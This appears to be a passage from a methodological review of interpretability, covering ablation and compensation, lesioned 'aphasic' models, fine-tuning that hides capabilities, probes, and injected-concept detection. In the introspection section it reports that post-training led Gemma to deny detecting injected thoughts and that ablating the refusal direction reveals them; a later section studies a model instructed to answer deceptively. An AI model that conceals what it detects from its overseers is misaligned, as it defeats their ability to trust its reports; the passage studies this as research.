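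A network's ability to compensate for ablated layers is odd, since nobody ablates layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks with substitutes. Rushing and Nanda propose that many heads can perform the same function and that the earliest of them usually does. On their account, when that head is ablated, the signal that the function is needed remains in the residual stream, and a later head responds to it. In support, they report that backup heads began to perform the main heads' function when given the residual stream that the main heads normally read.

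Rushing and Nanda also describe a simpler mechanism, which they call anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a token's score, and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. The early component's direct effect is $x$, but ablating it lowers the score by only $0.3x$, because the subtraction disappears as well. They traced much of the compensation in the last MLP layer to a small number of such neurons, although the neurons varied from prompt to prompt.

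### Compensation without a response to damage

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation in general works much like this. On their account, ablation releases an opposition that was already there rather than activating a backup.

They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for a little over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. A core neuron has one value on a statement and another on its partner, so the researchers could move it gradually from one to the other. They call its position the dose, $\lambda$. A dose of $+1$ is the neuron's normal value, $-1$ is its value on the partner statement, and $0$ is halfway between. At each dose, they measured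 how much another component $r$ contributed to the right verdict. The results lay close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. It pushes against the core even in the intact model, and pushes less when the core's signal weakens. If a researcher makes the core push toward the wrong verdict, the counterweight pushes toward the right one, which can look like a rescue. In a Gemma model, one neuron's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers moved the dose away from normal.

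Of the 81 components tested downstream of a core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of $+1$, $0$ and $-1$ predicted those at $\pm\tfrac{1}{2}$ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A component that switched on only after damage would have given a flat line followed by a rise. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked.

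The evidence for a general law is weaker than the title suggests, because it comes mainly from one task and one answer position. The researchers chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small, on the task where backup heads were first found, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

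The dose scale also clarifies what ordinary ablations do. Suppose a core neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 3, so one unit of dose is a distance of 1. Setting the neuron to zero puts it 3 below the midpoint. On the true statement, whose normal value is above the midpoint, that is a dose of −3, well beyond the value for a false statement. On the false statement it is a dose of +3, which triples the signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 when a pair's two values are close together.

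### Which surrounding components deserve suspicion

The head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose ablation cost 0.2 fits both accounts. Suppose that a single other component, B, made up the missing 0.3. B may be a backup that does nothing until the head is gone and then adds 0.3. Or it may be a counterweight that subtracts 0.3 while the head is working and stops when the head is gone. Ablating B as well can tell these apart:

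| Change in the right token's score | B is an idle backup | B is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the head | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ablate B | 0 | +0.3 |
| Ablate both | −0.5 | −0.2 |

A backup head that is idle in the intact reference model still complicates the explanation of the target's failure. An investigator who finds that the target lacks the primary head must also explain why no backup does the job there.

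A counterweight, a component that suppresses another's contribution, can cause a failure. Suppose a target model has a head as strong as the reference model's, but its counterweight subtracts 0.5 instead of 0.3. This would cancel the head's entire contribution, and an investigator who looked only at the output might report that the head was missing. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, investigators have more reason to suspect the components around the supposedly missing one than the word "repair" suggests, and the intact network is the place to look for them.

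Both patterns may exist. In the Hydra study, later attention layers accounted for most of the compensation after ablations early in the network, but after ablations at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from weaker opposition by MLP layers. Ahmad and colleagues would presumably explain the attention layers as counterweights too, but they did not test that model. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the layer that produces an output in the intact network is responsible for it, or the parts that compensate after an ablation are.

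### Controls for specificity

A fall in accuracy can also mean that the ablation damaged the model in general. Researchers usually check this by ablating something else and comparing the damage.

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, set the top-scoring induction head to zero in each of eight small models, measured the effect on a synthetic copying test, and ablated 24 random heads for comparison. In three models, removing the induction head had a larger effect than removing any of the random heads. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or not significant. Ablating the whole MLP layer beside the induction head hurt copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP layer.

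An MLP layer is much larger than a single head, so comparing the effects of removing them is not entirely fair. Even so, the comparison is a reason to be careful about inferring a component's role from its removal. An MLP layer cannot fetch a token from earlier in the text, so it cannot do the copying. But an investigator who relied on removal effects alone would rank it above the induction head, and might conclude that a target model fails because it lacks that MLP layer.

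A specific ablation should also leave other abilities intact. Saldaña Ulloa measured how much better Pythia-160M predicted real words than strings of consonants. Removing the induction head hardly changed this gap (from 4.32 to 4.36 bits per byte). This is weak evidence of specificity, because the untrained model already had a gap of 5.88. Most of the gap comes from the tokenizer, which cuts consonant strings into more pieces, so removing a head was unlikely to close it.

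In the same study, Saldaña Ulloa tested whether ablations could damage comprehension and production separately, as strokes can. A model passed the comprehension test if it gave the right word a higher probability than a competitor, and the production test if it wrote the right word under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word in the whole vocabulary, so any model that passed the production test also passed the comprehension test. More finely graded scores did not solve the problem, since both included the probability of the right word, and Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claim that ablations could damage the two abilities separately. Two tests can show that an ablation is specific only if their scores can vary independently.

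Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, set stricter conditions. They wanted to know whether language models contain features that detect ungrammatical sentences. To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then set the candidate features to zero and required three results:

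- Ungrammatical sentences become more probable, and by more than after the ablation of equally many random features.
- The probability of grammatical sentences barely changes.
- The ablation favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones, again by more than the random ablation does.

Across six models and 13 grammatical phenomena, ungrammatical sentences usually became more probable, as required, but the other two requirements were mostly not met. Only one phenomenon, in GPT-2, met all three requirements with statistical significance.

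The results for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 show why a random control is not enough. Ablating the candidate features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, while ablating random features lowered it by 0.02. But ablating the candidates also raised the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.23. The candidates therefore seem to affect both kinds of sentence, though the random control alone would suggest that they detect bad grammar. Hardy and Padó note that real detectors might still exist, since their score or the autoencoders may have missed them.

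### Artificial aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. Speech in Broca's aphasia is effortful and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to produce both types by damaging language models. They used OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, a related model in which each layer has 64 small subnetworks called experts and uses eight of them for each token.

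In one study, researchers trained copies of language models on transcripts from patients with aphasia and ranked each model's components by how much they contributed to learning each type of aphasia. They then overwrote the weights of the top 0.5% to 2% with random numbers and tested the damaged models on the text-based items of a clinical test scored from 0 to 100. These targeted lesions lowered the scores more than random lesions of the same size did. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with a random lesion replied that it was doing well, while OLMoE with a lesion targeting Broca's aphasia replied only "Yes".

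The random lesions matched the targeted ones in size but not necessarily in importance. A component that matters for all language would probably rank high for both types of aphasia, and removing it would do more harm than removing a component chosen at random. Comparing the two targeted lesions is more informative. In OLMo, Broca and Wernicke lesions soon lowered the score by similar amounts, as one would expect if both removed general-purpose components. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more harm than the Broca lesions as they grew, so the rankings there may have picked out something more specific.

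*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) examines 112,426 outputs from five damaged models of about a billion parameters. Its main comparison is between damage to attention matrices and damage to MLP matrices in the same model and layer, with the same fraction of weights set to zero. This comparison does not use random lesions. A language model scored the outputs for symptoms of aphasia. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage, so neither did much more harm overall. The mix of symptoms differed modestly. MLP damage more often produced vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage more often produced problems of fluency and word form. Replacing the weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results.

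The damaged models did not closely resemble patients. Word-finding failures appeared in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the models' responses, while repetitive loops were four times as common in the models. Roll and colleagues treat the symptoms that follow a lesion as stress-test results and caution against reading them as a description of what the component normally does.

### What a removal effect licenses

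Removal effects also depend on the size of the model. Lesions to a single layer produced the symptoms that Roll and colleagues counted in the billion-parameter models, but no detectable symptoms in a model with 7 billion parameters. When the researchers damaged several layers of the larger model at once, the difference between attention and MLP reappeared. After they set a quarter of the weights in one type of MLP matrix to zero, 41% of responses contained repetitive loops, while damage to an attention matrix left the rate near its normal 2%. The larger model has the same kinds of matrices, so a likely explanation is that the rest of its network can better compensate for the loss of one layer.

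Comparing several intact models can test whether a component explains the differences between them. Across the eight models in Saldaña Ulloa's study, those with a higher top induction score tended to gain more from earlier text, but the relationship was not statistically significant (rank correlation 0.57, $p = 0.14$). Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship. The ablations gave clear results in three of these models, but explaining why one model fails where another succeeds requires evidence from comparing models, and that evidence was inconclusive.

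A well-controlled ablation supports a claim only about the model that was ablated. Suppose removing an attention head from a transformer ruins its accuracy at phone-book lookup under several types of ablation, while removing comparable heads does not, and the model's other abilities survive. The investigator can then say that the head matters for this task, given the rest of this transformer. If accuracy had hardly changed, the investigator could say only that this transformer can do the task without the head, since another component might have compensated for its loss. Neither result shows how well a Mamba model would do the task if it had an attention head, because its other components were trained without one.

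## Removing components from a model that lacks the capability

Researchers can also ablate parts of the target model. If the target starts to succeed once a part is removed, the capability was latent and the removed part is a suppressing component, meaning that its activity lowers performance. The Sprague effect, in which a second brain lesion partly restores sight, is the same kind of evidence. Ablating the target gives more direct evidence than ablating a reference model, because the target is the model whose failure needs explaining. Deleting a head is also unlikely to give the target a new ability, such as counting or copying, whereas a transplanted head might bring the ability with it.

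### Models that seemed to forget how to count

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, and it often damages the model's other abilities. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning deletes those abilities or only hides them. They used artificial tasks so they would know exactly what each model had learned.

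Their main model was a transformer with about 3 million parameters. It received a string of letters from an artificial grammar and an instruction, such as to count the a's in the last 40 positions. After the model had learned this and several related tasks, the researchers fine-tuned it only to count b's. In some versions, they arranged the fine-tuning strings so that the number of b's was always one more than the number of a's. A model that can count a's can then get the right answer by counting them and adding one.

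Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. If $f$ is the old capability, the fine-tuned model computes $g \circ f$, where the wrapper $g$ makes a small change to $f$'s output. Here $f$ counts the a's and $g$ adds one. If removing $g$ restores the old performance, the researchers say they have revived the capability.

In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions in the original training were about a's, every fine-tuning string contained the extra b, and the learning rate (the size of each training update) was the lowest of three. After 10,000 steps, accuracy at counting a's had fallen from 100% to 2.3% on ordinary strings. Accuracy at counting b's was 99.9% on strings with exactly one extra b and 0% on the others. A researcher who tested only strings with exactly one extra b would wrongly conclude both that the model had learned to count b's and that it had forgotten how to count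 a's.

To find the wrapper, the researchers measured the model's loss $L$ on counting a's and estimated how it would change if they deleted each neuron. For a neuron with weights $\theta_i$,

$$L(\theta_i = 0) \approx L(\theta) - \theta_i \cdot \nabla_{\theta_i} L.$$

The researchers set the neurons with the largest product $\theta_i \cdot \nabla_{\theta_i} L$ to zero, all at once and without further training. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough for the model to count a's well again, but its accuracy on b's fell. In a second kind of model, where the researchers had written the counting program directly into the weights, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60 points. That model still gave many different answers after the deletion, so the improvement did not come from repeating one common count.

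The method uses the correct answers to the lost task to choose which components to delete, so a long enough search might assemble an ability the model never had. That is unlikely with only fifteen deletions, but running the same search on a model that had never learned to count a's would be a good check.

### Partial recovery and real loss

The result depended on how the researchers fine-tuned the model. If b's were rare in the original training, they found wrappers at the lowest learning rate whether or not the fine-tuning strings contained the extra b. At the middle rate, they found wrappers only if some of the strings contained it, and at the highest rate only if all of them did.

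When b's had been common in the original training, fine-tuning at the highest learning rate produced what Jain and colleagues call an inhibitor, a wrapper that blocks the old capability instead of reusing it. Pruning then restored the capability only in part, and only in models fine-tuned without the extra b. In the models with a hand-written counting program, a very high learning rate damaged the program, and even retraining on a's at a low rate did not restore it. Fine-tuning can therefore suppress a capability or destroy it, depending on the learning rate.

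A wrapper can also depend on the wording of the instruction. In another experiment, the model had three instruction tokens that all meant "count", and the researchers fine-tuned it to count b's using only one of them. Afterward, the model could no longer count a's when given that token, but it still counted them perfectly with the other two, provided that b's had been common enough in the original training.

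Jain and colleagues also measured how quickly a model regained a lost ability when retrained. They fine-tuned a 91-million-parameter model that wrote children's stories to stop including plot twists, partly by training it on stories that were labelled as having a twist but had none. Twists then appeared in 12% of its stories, rising to 56% after 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists. A control model that had never seen a twist in its original training also started at 12% but reached only 31%. These percentages are rough. Almost all the figures reported for this experiment are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories.

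Later work shows that relearning speed is limited evidence because it depends on how long a network was fine-tuned. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar with several levels of rules and were then fine-tuned on data without some of those rules. The networks soon stopped using the deleted rules, but their internal representations of the rules faded much more slowly. After the networks stopped using the rules but before the representations faded, they relearned most of the deleted rules much faster than a network with random weights learned them. After longer fine-tuning, this advantage disappeared, and at three levels of the grammar the fine-tuned networks were slower than the random one. The wrapper account may therefore describe an early stage of forgetting.

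Slow relearning does not prove that a capability is absent either, because something in the model may strongly oppose relearning. *DETER* (2026) compares ways of keeping medical knowledge out of a language model. One group of models never saw the medical data, while another was trained from early on to suppress it. At about a billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as the unexposed model to reach the same loss. An investigator who measured absence by relearning speed would conclude that the suppressed model lacked more medical knowledge than a model that had never learned any.

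The damage from ordinary fine-tuning may also be too spread out for pruning to undo. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), performance collapsed on at least one benchmark in 13 of 14 fine-tuning runs. In one case, medical training improved a model's medical answers but drastically reduced its accuracy in mathematics. The paper separates each change in the weights into a few strong components that serve the new task and a broad remainder that resembles random noise. If the remainder causes most of the harm, no small group of neurons suppresses the old ability, though undoing the right part of the weight change might still restore it.

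### Detecting an injected concept

In the counting experiments, the researchers created the suppression themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks for suppression in models that other people trained. It studies a model's ability to notice that someone has interfered with its activations.

Most of the experiments use Gemma3-27B, a language model with 62 layers. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, the researchers record the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for a set of unrelated words. They then tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half of the trials. They ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials they add the concept's vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream at a middle layer, and on control trials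 they add nothing.

A second language model judges whether each answer is coherent and claims to notice an injected thought. The detection rate is the share of injection trials with an answer that meets both conditions, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for control trials. A stricter score also requires the answer to identify the right concept. In the study, a model counts as having the capability only if its detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate.

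The base model, which has had no training as an assistant, fails by this rule. It claimed to notice a thought on 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so its answers did not depend on whether there was an injection. The instruction-tuned model, which has had that training, gave no false alarms but missed most injections, detecting 10.8% of them at strength 2. Detection also varied greatly by concept. At strength 4, the model detected garlic on every trial and mirrors on none, although on one mirrors trial it denied noticing a thought and then discussed the limits of self-perception.

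The researchers suspected that training a model to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts, and that this denial hides real detections. Earlier work had linked refusal to a single direction in the residual stream. When the researchers removed this direction from the instruction-tuned model, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injection trials in which the model also named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

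The base model's failure seems to have a different cause, the absence of machinery that the instruction-tuned model has. In the instruction-tuned model, the study found features in later layers, which it calls gates, that push the answer towards "No". They are most active when there is no injection and less active when the researchers add a concept vector or its opposite. Resetting the gates to their no-injection values on injection trials at strength 4 reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the base model, the gates respond much more weakly to injections, and ablating any single layer's attention or MLP had no meaningful effect on detection.

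The gates, which promote "No", were also still present after the researchers removed the refusal direction. It remains unclear how this direction suppresses detection.

### Which stage of training matters

OLMo-3.1-32B is useful for this question because its developers published a copy from each stage of training. The base model gave many false alarms, and so did the next copy, which had learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The fine-tuned copy's detection rate was 11.5 points below its false-alarm rate. The scoring may explain some of this unexpected gap, since an injection can garble an answer and garbled answers count as misses.

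The third copy had gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable and the worse one less probable. Its false alarm rate fell to about zero, and its detection rate was 9.8 percentage points higher than that. The ability had therefore appeared before the last stage, reinforcement learning.

To find out what in DPO mattered, the researchers trained the second copy again in several ways on 5,000 of these pairs:

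| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with better and worse answers randomly swapped | +0.6 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitation of the better answers only | −13.5 |

Contrast between good and bad answers therefore seems necessary, at least among the methods the researchers tried. The subject of the pairs mattered less, since leaving out any one subject, such as mathematics or safety, still gave a positive score. But DPO alone doesn't account for Gemma's ability. Applying it to the Gemma base model gave a best score of +4.6, compared with +38.2 for the official instruction-tuned version.

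Post-training thus appears to have given Gemma most of its mechanism for detecting injections, but also to have trained it to deny detecting them.

### Better discrimination or a greater readiness to say yes

A model that says yes more often will detect more injections even if it is no better at telling injections from controls. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for the same problem in human observers, separates the two. It assumes that every trial produces some amount of internal evidence, that this amount follows a bell curve, and that the curve for injection trials is the same shape as the one for control trials but shifted upwards. The model says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. With a detection rate $H$ and a false-alarm rate $F$,

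$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on the bell curve. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the two curves, and it is zero when the model cannot tell the trials apart. The bias $c$ gives the position of the threshold, with higher values meaning more reluctance to say yes.

After the removal of the refusal direction, $H = 0.638$ and $F = 0.073$, so

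$$d' = 0.35 - (-1.45) \approx 1.81, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.35 - 1.45) = 0.55.$$

Before the removal, $F$ was 0, and $z(0)$ is minus infinity, so $d'$ has no finite value. A common correction replaces zero false alarms in $N$ control trials with a rate of $1/(2N)$. The result then depends on $N$, as the table shows for two illustrative values:

| Model | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
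| Base | 41.7% | 42.3% | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| Instruction-tuned, if $N = 100$ | 10.8% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| Instruction-tuned, if $N = 1{,}000$ | 10.8% | 0.05% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |

The model clearly became much more likely to say yes. Whether it also became better at telling injections from controls (its sensitivity) is uncertain, because that depends on the original false-alarm rate. If that rate was 0.5%, sensitivity improved, but if it was 0.05%, sensitivity got slightly worse. The break-even rate is about 0.12%, which would take thousands of control trials to measure well.

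Lowering only the original model's threshold until it gave the same 7.3% of false alarms would produce a detection rate of 45% if its $d'$ is 1.34, and 73% if it is 2.05. The observed 63.8% lies between these. Subtracting false alarms from detections, as the study often does, does not remove the problem, because lowering the threshold this far with $d'$ fixed at 2.05 would raise the difference from about 11 points to 65.

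The theory fits these data imperfectly, since detection rates are near 0% for some concepts and near 100% for others, unlike a single bell curve. Before the removal, the model named the right concept in about 43% of its detections (4.6 out of 10.8), and afterwards in about 38% (24.1 out of 63.8). Most of the added detections were therefore about as informative as the earlier ones, which would be surprising if the model had started to say yes at random.

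Both readings support suppression as the explanation for the missing capability. The altered model's low threshold would be useless without evidence to apply it to, as the base model shows. But in one reading the refusal direction interferes with detection itself, while in the other the model detects the injections about equally well with or without the refusal direction, which affects only whether the model reports them.

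### Controls for a claim of recovery

Removing random directions tests whether any damage of the same size would have helped. The introspection study ran this control on Gemma and four other models, using random directions matched in size to the refusal direction. Removing the refusal direction raised the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate by up to 58.2 points in Gemma and up to 14.6 in OLMo, while removing random directions mostly left it at or below its original level. These are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength. Each combination had only ten control trials, and a model with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would show no false alarms in ten independent trials about a third of the time. The control makes general damage an unlikely explanation, but it gives little evidence about small changes in false alarms.

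False alarms can also depend on details of the prompt. Each prompt in the study includes a trial number from 1 to 10, and the 0% false-alarm rate holds for that range. With "Trial 30" instead, the model reliably reported a thought about apples that nobody had injected.

Control trials also cannot rule out that the injection itself biases the model towards "yes". Victor Godet, whose work the study discusses, found that injections in a Mistral model shifted the answers to questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3 about as much as the answer to whether it detected an injection. A researcher can test for this bias by asking unrelated questions during injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* instead argues that if detection came from a single direction that promotes "yes", adding a vector and adding its opposite could not both cause it. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detects,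 the researchers injected the difference between the two concept vectors in both directions, and in 23.3% of pairs both injections caused detection. A single fixed "yes" direction therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although it may be part of it.

Another experiment shows why researchers need to report both detection and false-alarm rates. The researchers fine-tuned five models on pairs of answers in which the better answer affirmed having some functional equivalent of inner states and the worse one denied it. At strength 2, this increased the difference between detections and false alarms in all five models, with false alarms still near zero. Training the models to use emotional language also raised detections, so it too would have looked like a recovery if the researchers had not measured false alarms, which rose sharply.

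Tests on unrelated tasks show what else a removal changes. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) describes neurons that respond strongly to both programming terms and numbers, so deleting them to affect one skill could harm another. At higher injection strengths, Gemma without its refusal direction gave less coherent answers. The introspection study checked for wider side effects only with a different intervention, which added a trained vector to the model. The vector raised detection by about 75 points with no false alarms, but the model's success at a related task, recognising text that someone else had inserted as its own earlier reply, fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. Removing the refusal direction may have similar side effects.

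### Whether the suppressing part caused the deficit

Even a recovery that passes all these controls may not explain why the target differs from the reference model. Suppose that in the reference model a copying head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and a suppressing component subtracts 0.3, so the token leads its nearest rival by 0.2. In the target, the head adds only 0.2 and the suppressing component still subtracts 0.3, so the right token trails its rival by 0.1. Removing the suppressing component from the target restores the lead of 0.2, but that component is the same in both models, and removing it only compensates for the weaker head. An investigator therefore has to measure the suppressing component in the reference model as well.

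Removing a component from a finished model does not by itself show how training produced the deficit. Jain and colleagues knew that fine-tuning had produced their wrappers because they had copies of each model from before and after. The evidence for Gemma is less direct. The refusal direction lowers detection in the finished model, and training the model to affirm inner states raises it, which fits the idea that learning to deny them caused the low rate. Confirming this would require repeating Gemma's training without the examples that teach denial and checking whether detection is higher.

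The same explanation may not apply to other models. In OLMo, removing the refusal direction made almost no difference on average at strength 2, so most of its missed detections at that strength probably have another cause.

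## Probing for information the model has but does not use

Ablating parts of a model can reveal a latent capability only if one of those parts is suppressing it. A model may also fail without any such suppression, even though its activations contain the information needed for the right answer. A probe can test for that information. If a model misreads a chart but a probe can read the correct values from an early layer, the early layers have extracted the information, and the investigator should look for the fault in later parts of the model. If no probe can read the values anywhere, the fault may be in the early layers, though a failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one.

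### Training a probe

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, used probes to find out why models that accept images often misread scatter plots. Each object in their plots has its own combination of shape and colour, such as a red square. The researchers ran the plots through a model with fixed weights and recorded the activations at one layer. For each object, they then trained a probe to predict its coordinates from the recorded vector $h$. A linear probe gives every possible answer $k$ a score and picks the highest:

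$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \,(w_k \cdot h + b_k).$$

Training changes only the probe's own weights, $w_k$ and $b_k$, until the right answers score highest on labelled examples.

A probe has to be tested on new examples. Tartaglini and colleagues trained their probes on 1,200 plots and tested them on 400. The training plots covered every row and column of an 8-by-8 grid but left out 16 of the 64 positions, which were kept for the test, so a probe that had only memorised positions would have failed. The researchers trained separate probes at successive layers, which also showed where the coordinates became harder to read.

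### Selectivity and shortcuts

A probe can score well by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. To check for this, researchers train a second probe of the same kind on arbitrary labels. In a study of parts of speech, for example, they might give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it fixed between training and test. The model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the list. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

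$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on arbitrary labels}.$$

Suppose one probe scores 95% on the real labels and 80% on the arbitrary ones, while a simpler probe scores 90% and 30%. The simpler probe is better evidence about the model, because its selectivity is 60 points instead of 15.

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) includes a control of this type, which shuffles the labels at random. Shuffling is a weaker control than a fixed random list because, if every image gets its own random label, any probe will score near chance on new images, however much it can memorise.

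High selectivity doesn't rule out shortcuts either. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent the colour of node A in a diagram. At some places in the image, their first probes scored 100% by reporting whatever colour was there, without identifying node A. The researchers then added training diagrams with no node A, for which the correct answer was "absent". The shortcut didn't work on these diagrams, and the probes stopped using it.

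### What a failed probe leaves open

A linear probe finds information only if a linear function can extract it from $h$. Suppose two coordinates of $h$ are each 0 or 1, and the property of interest is whether they differ. No straight line separates the two cases in which they differ from the two in which they match, so a linear probe must get at least one of the four wrong. A small nonlinear probe could get all four right. A probe that reads one position at a time can also miss information that is spread over many positions in the text or image, because each position may hold too little of it.

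The researcher may also have recorded the wrong vector. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, notes that a block of a Mamba model returns its own output and the residual stream separately, and that the stream after the block is the sum of the two. If a researcher saves only the returned residual stream, the saved vector is one block behind. Near either end of the network, it differs from the right one by over 90% in relative distance. When a researcher compares a transformer with a Mamba model, this mistake could make information look absent from the Mamba model.

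A failed probe therefore shows only that this type of probe, trained on this much data, could not extract the information at this location in the network.

### Readable information and used information

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested whether a vision transformer uses the information that probes can read from it. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the patches, and the network bases its answer on this token. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes, from one to ten, which it did without error.

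They then took an image with two shapes, made a copy with one shape removed, and patched activations between the two runs. In one experiment, they patched only the token of the remaining shape, which is in the same place in both images. Patching this token in the middle layers from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. The token therefore carried some information about the total, even though probes at those layers could read the count from such tokens only poorly.

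The pattern reversed in the final layers, where probes read the count from the shape tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching these tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but patching it had an effect only in the last layers.

The network's design explains part of this. After the last attention layer, nothing in the shape tokens can reach the CLS token, so a count that is readable in the shape tokens at that point can't affect the answer. In the middle layers, later attention may overwrite a patched CLS token with new information from the shape tokens. The tokens that were influential but hard to read are more surprising, although a nonlinear probe might have read them better. Their information seems to have been rough, since with three or four shapes, patching moved the answer towards the other image's count but often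 fell short of it. The patterns held across 20 pairs of images, all tested on one trained network.

That network counted perfectly and still contained readable information that it did not use. Finding such information in a failing model therefore shows a fault only if the investigator also knows that a working model would have used it at that point.

Even a single probe can mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 language model, when it was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely each feature's direction $d_i$ aligns with the probe's direction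 $w$, and then by how strongly each feature influenced the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance alone would give fewer than one.

Removing 16 of the features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's answer flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. Part of this gap is expected, because the shared features were chosen for their influence on the answer. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% of answers flipped for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The probe-only features seem to have some influence, but less than their weight in the probe suggests. The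 researchers found more influential features when they also considered how active each feature was. Removing a set chosen this way flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the features most aligned with the probe.

In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The features had been pushing the model towards answering "True" whether or not the statement was true, so the flips did not make it more truthful.

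### Refitting the probe after an ablation

A common test of whether a model uses what a probe reads is to ablate the probe's direction. If $\hat{w}$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the ablation replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

Jiang shows that the information usually survives the ablation, so the change in accuracy does not establish whether the model needed the information, though researchers often take a large loss as evidence that it did and no loss as evidence that it did not.

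Suppose the activations store a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read the second copy. The model's accuracy collapses if later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second, although $y$ is still available in both cases.

To see whether this happens in practice, Jiang trained small four-layer models of five designs: a transformer, two kinds of Mamba and two older recurrent networks. The tasks were to determine whether the number of ones seen so far is odd (parity), to track the order of three items through a series of rearrangements, and to track how deeply brackets are nested. After each ablation, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. For parity in a Mamba model, the original probe scored 98.7% and the new one 98.8%. In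 58 of 60 runs across all tasks and designs, the new probe's score was within 0.02 of the original's on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1.

These ablations reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third on the bracket task and by at most 4.9% on parity and rearrangement. A new probe could still read the information after the ablations in all three tasks, so the drops in accuracy don't establish that the models used it on the bracket task and ignored it on the other two.

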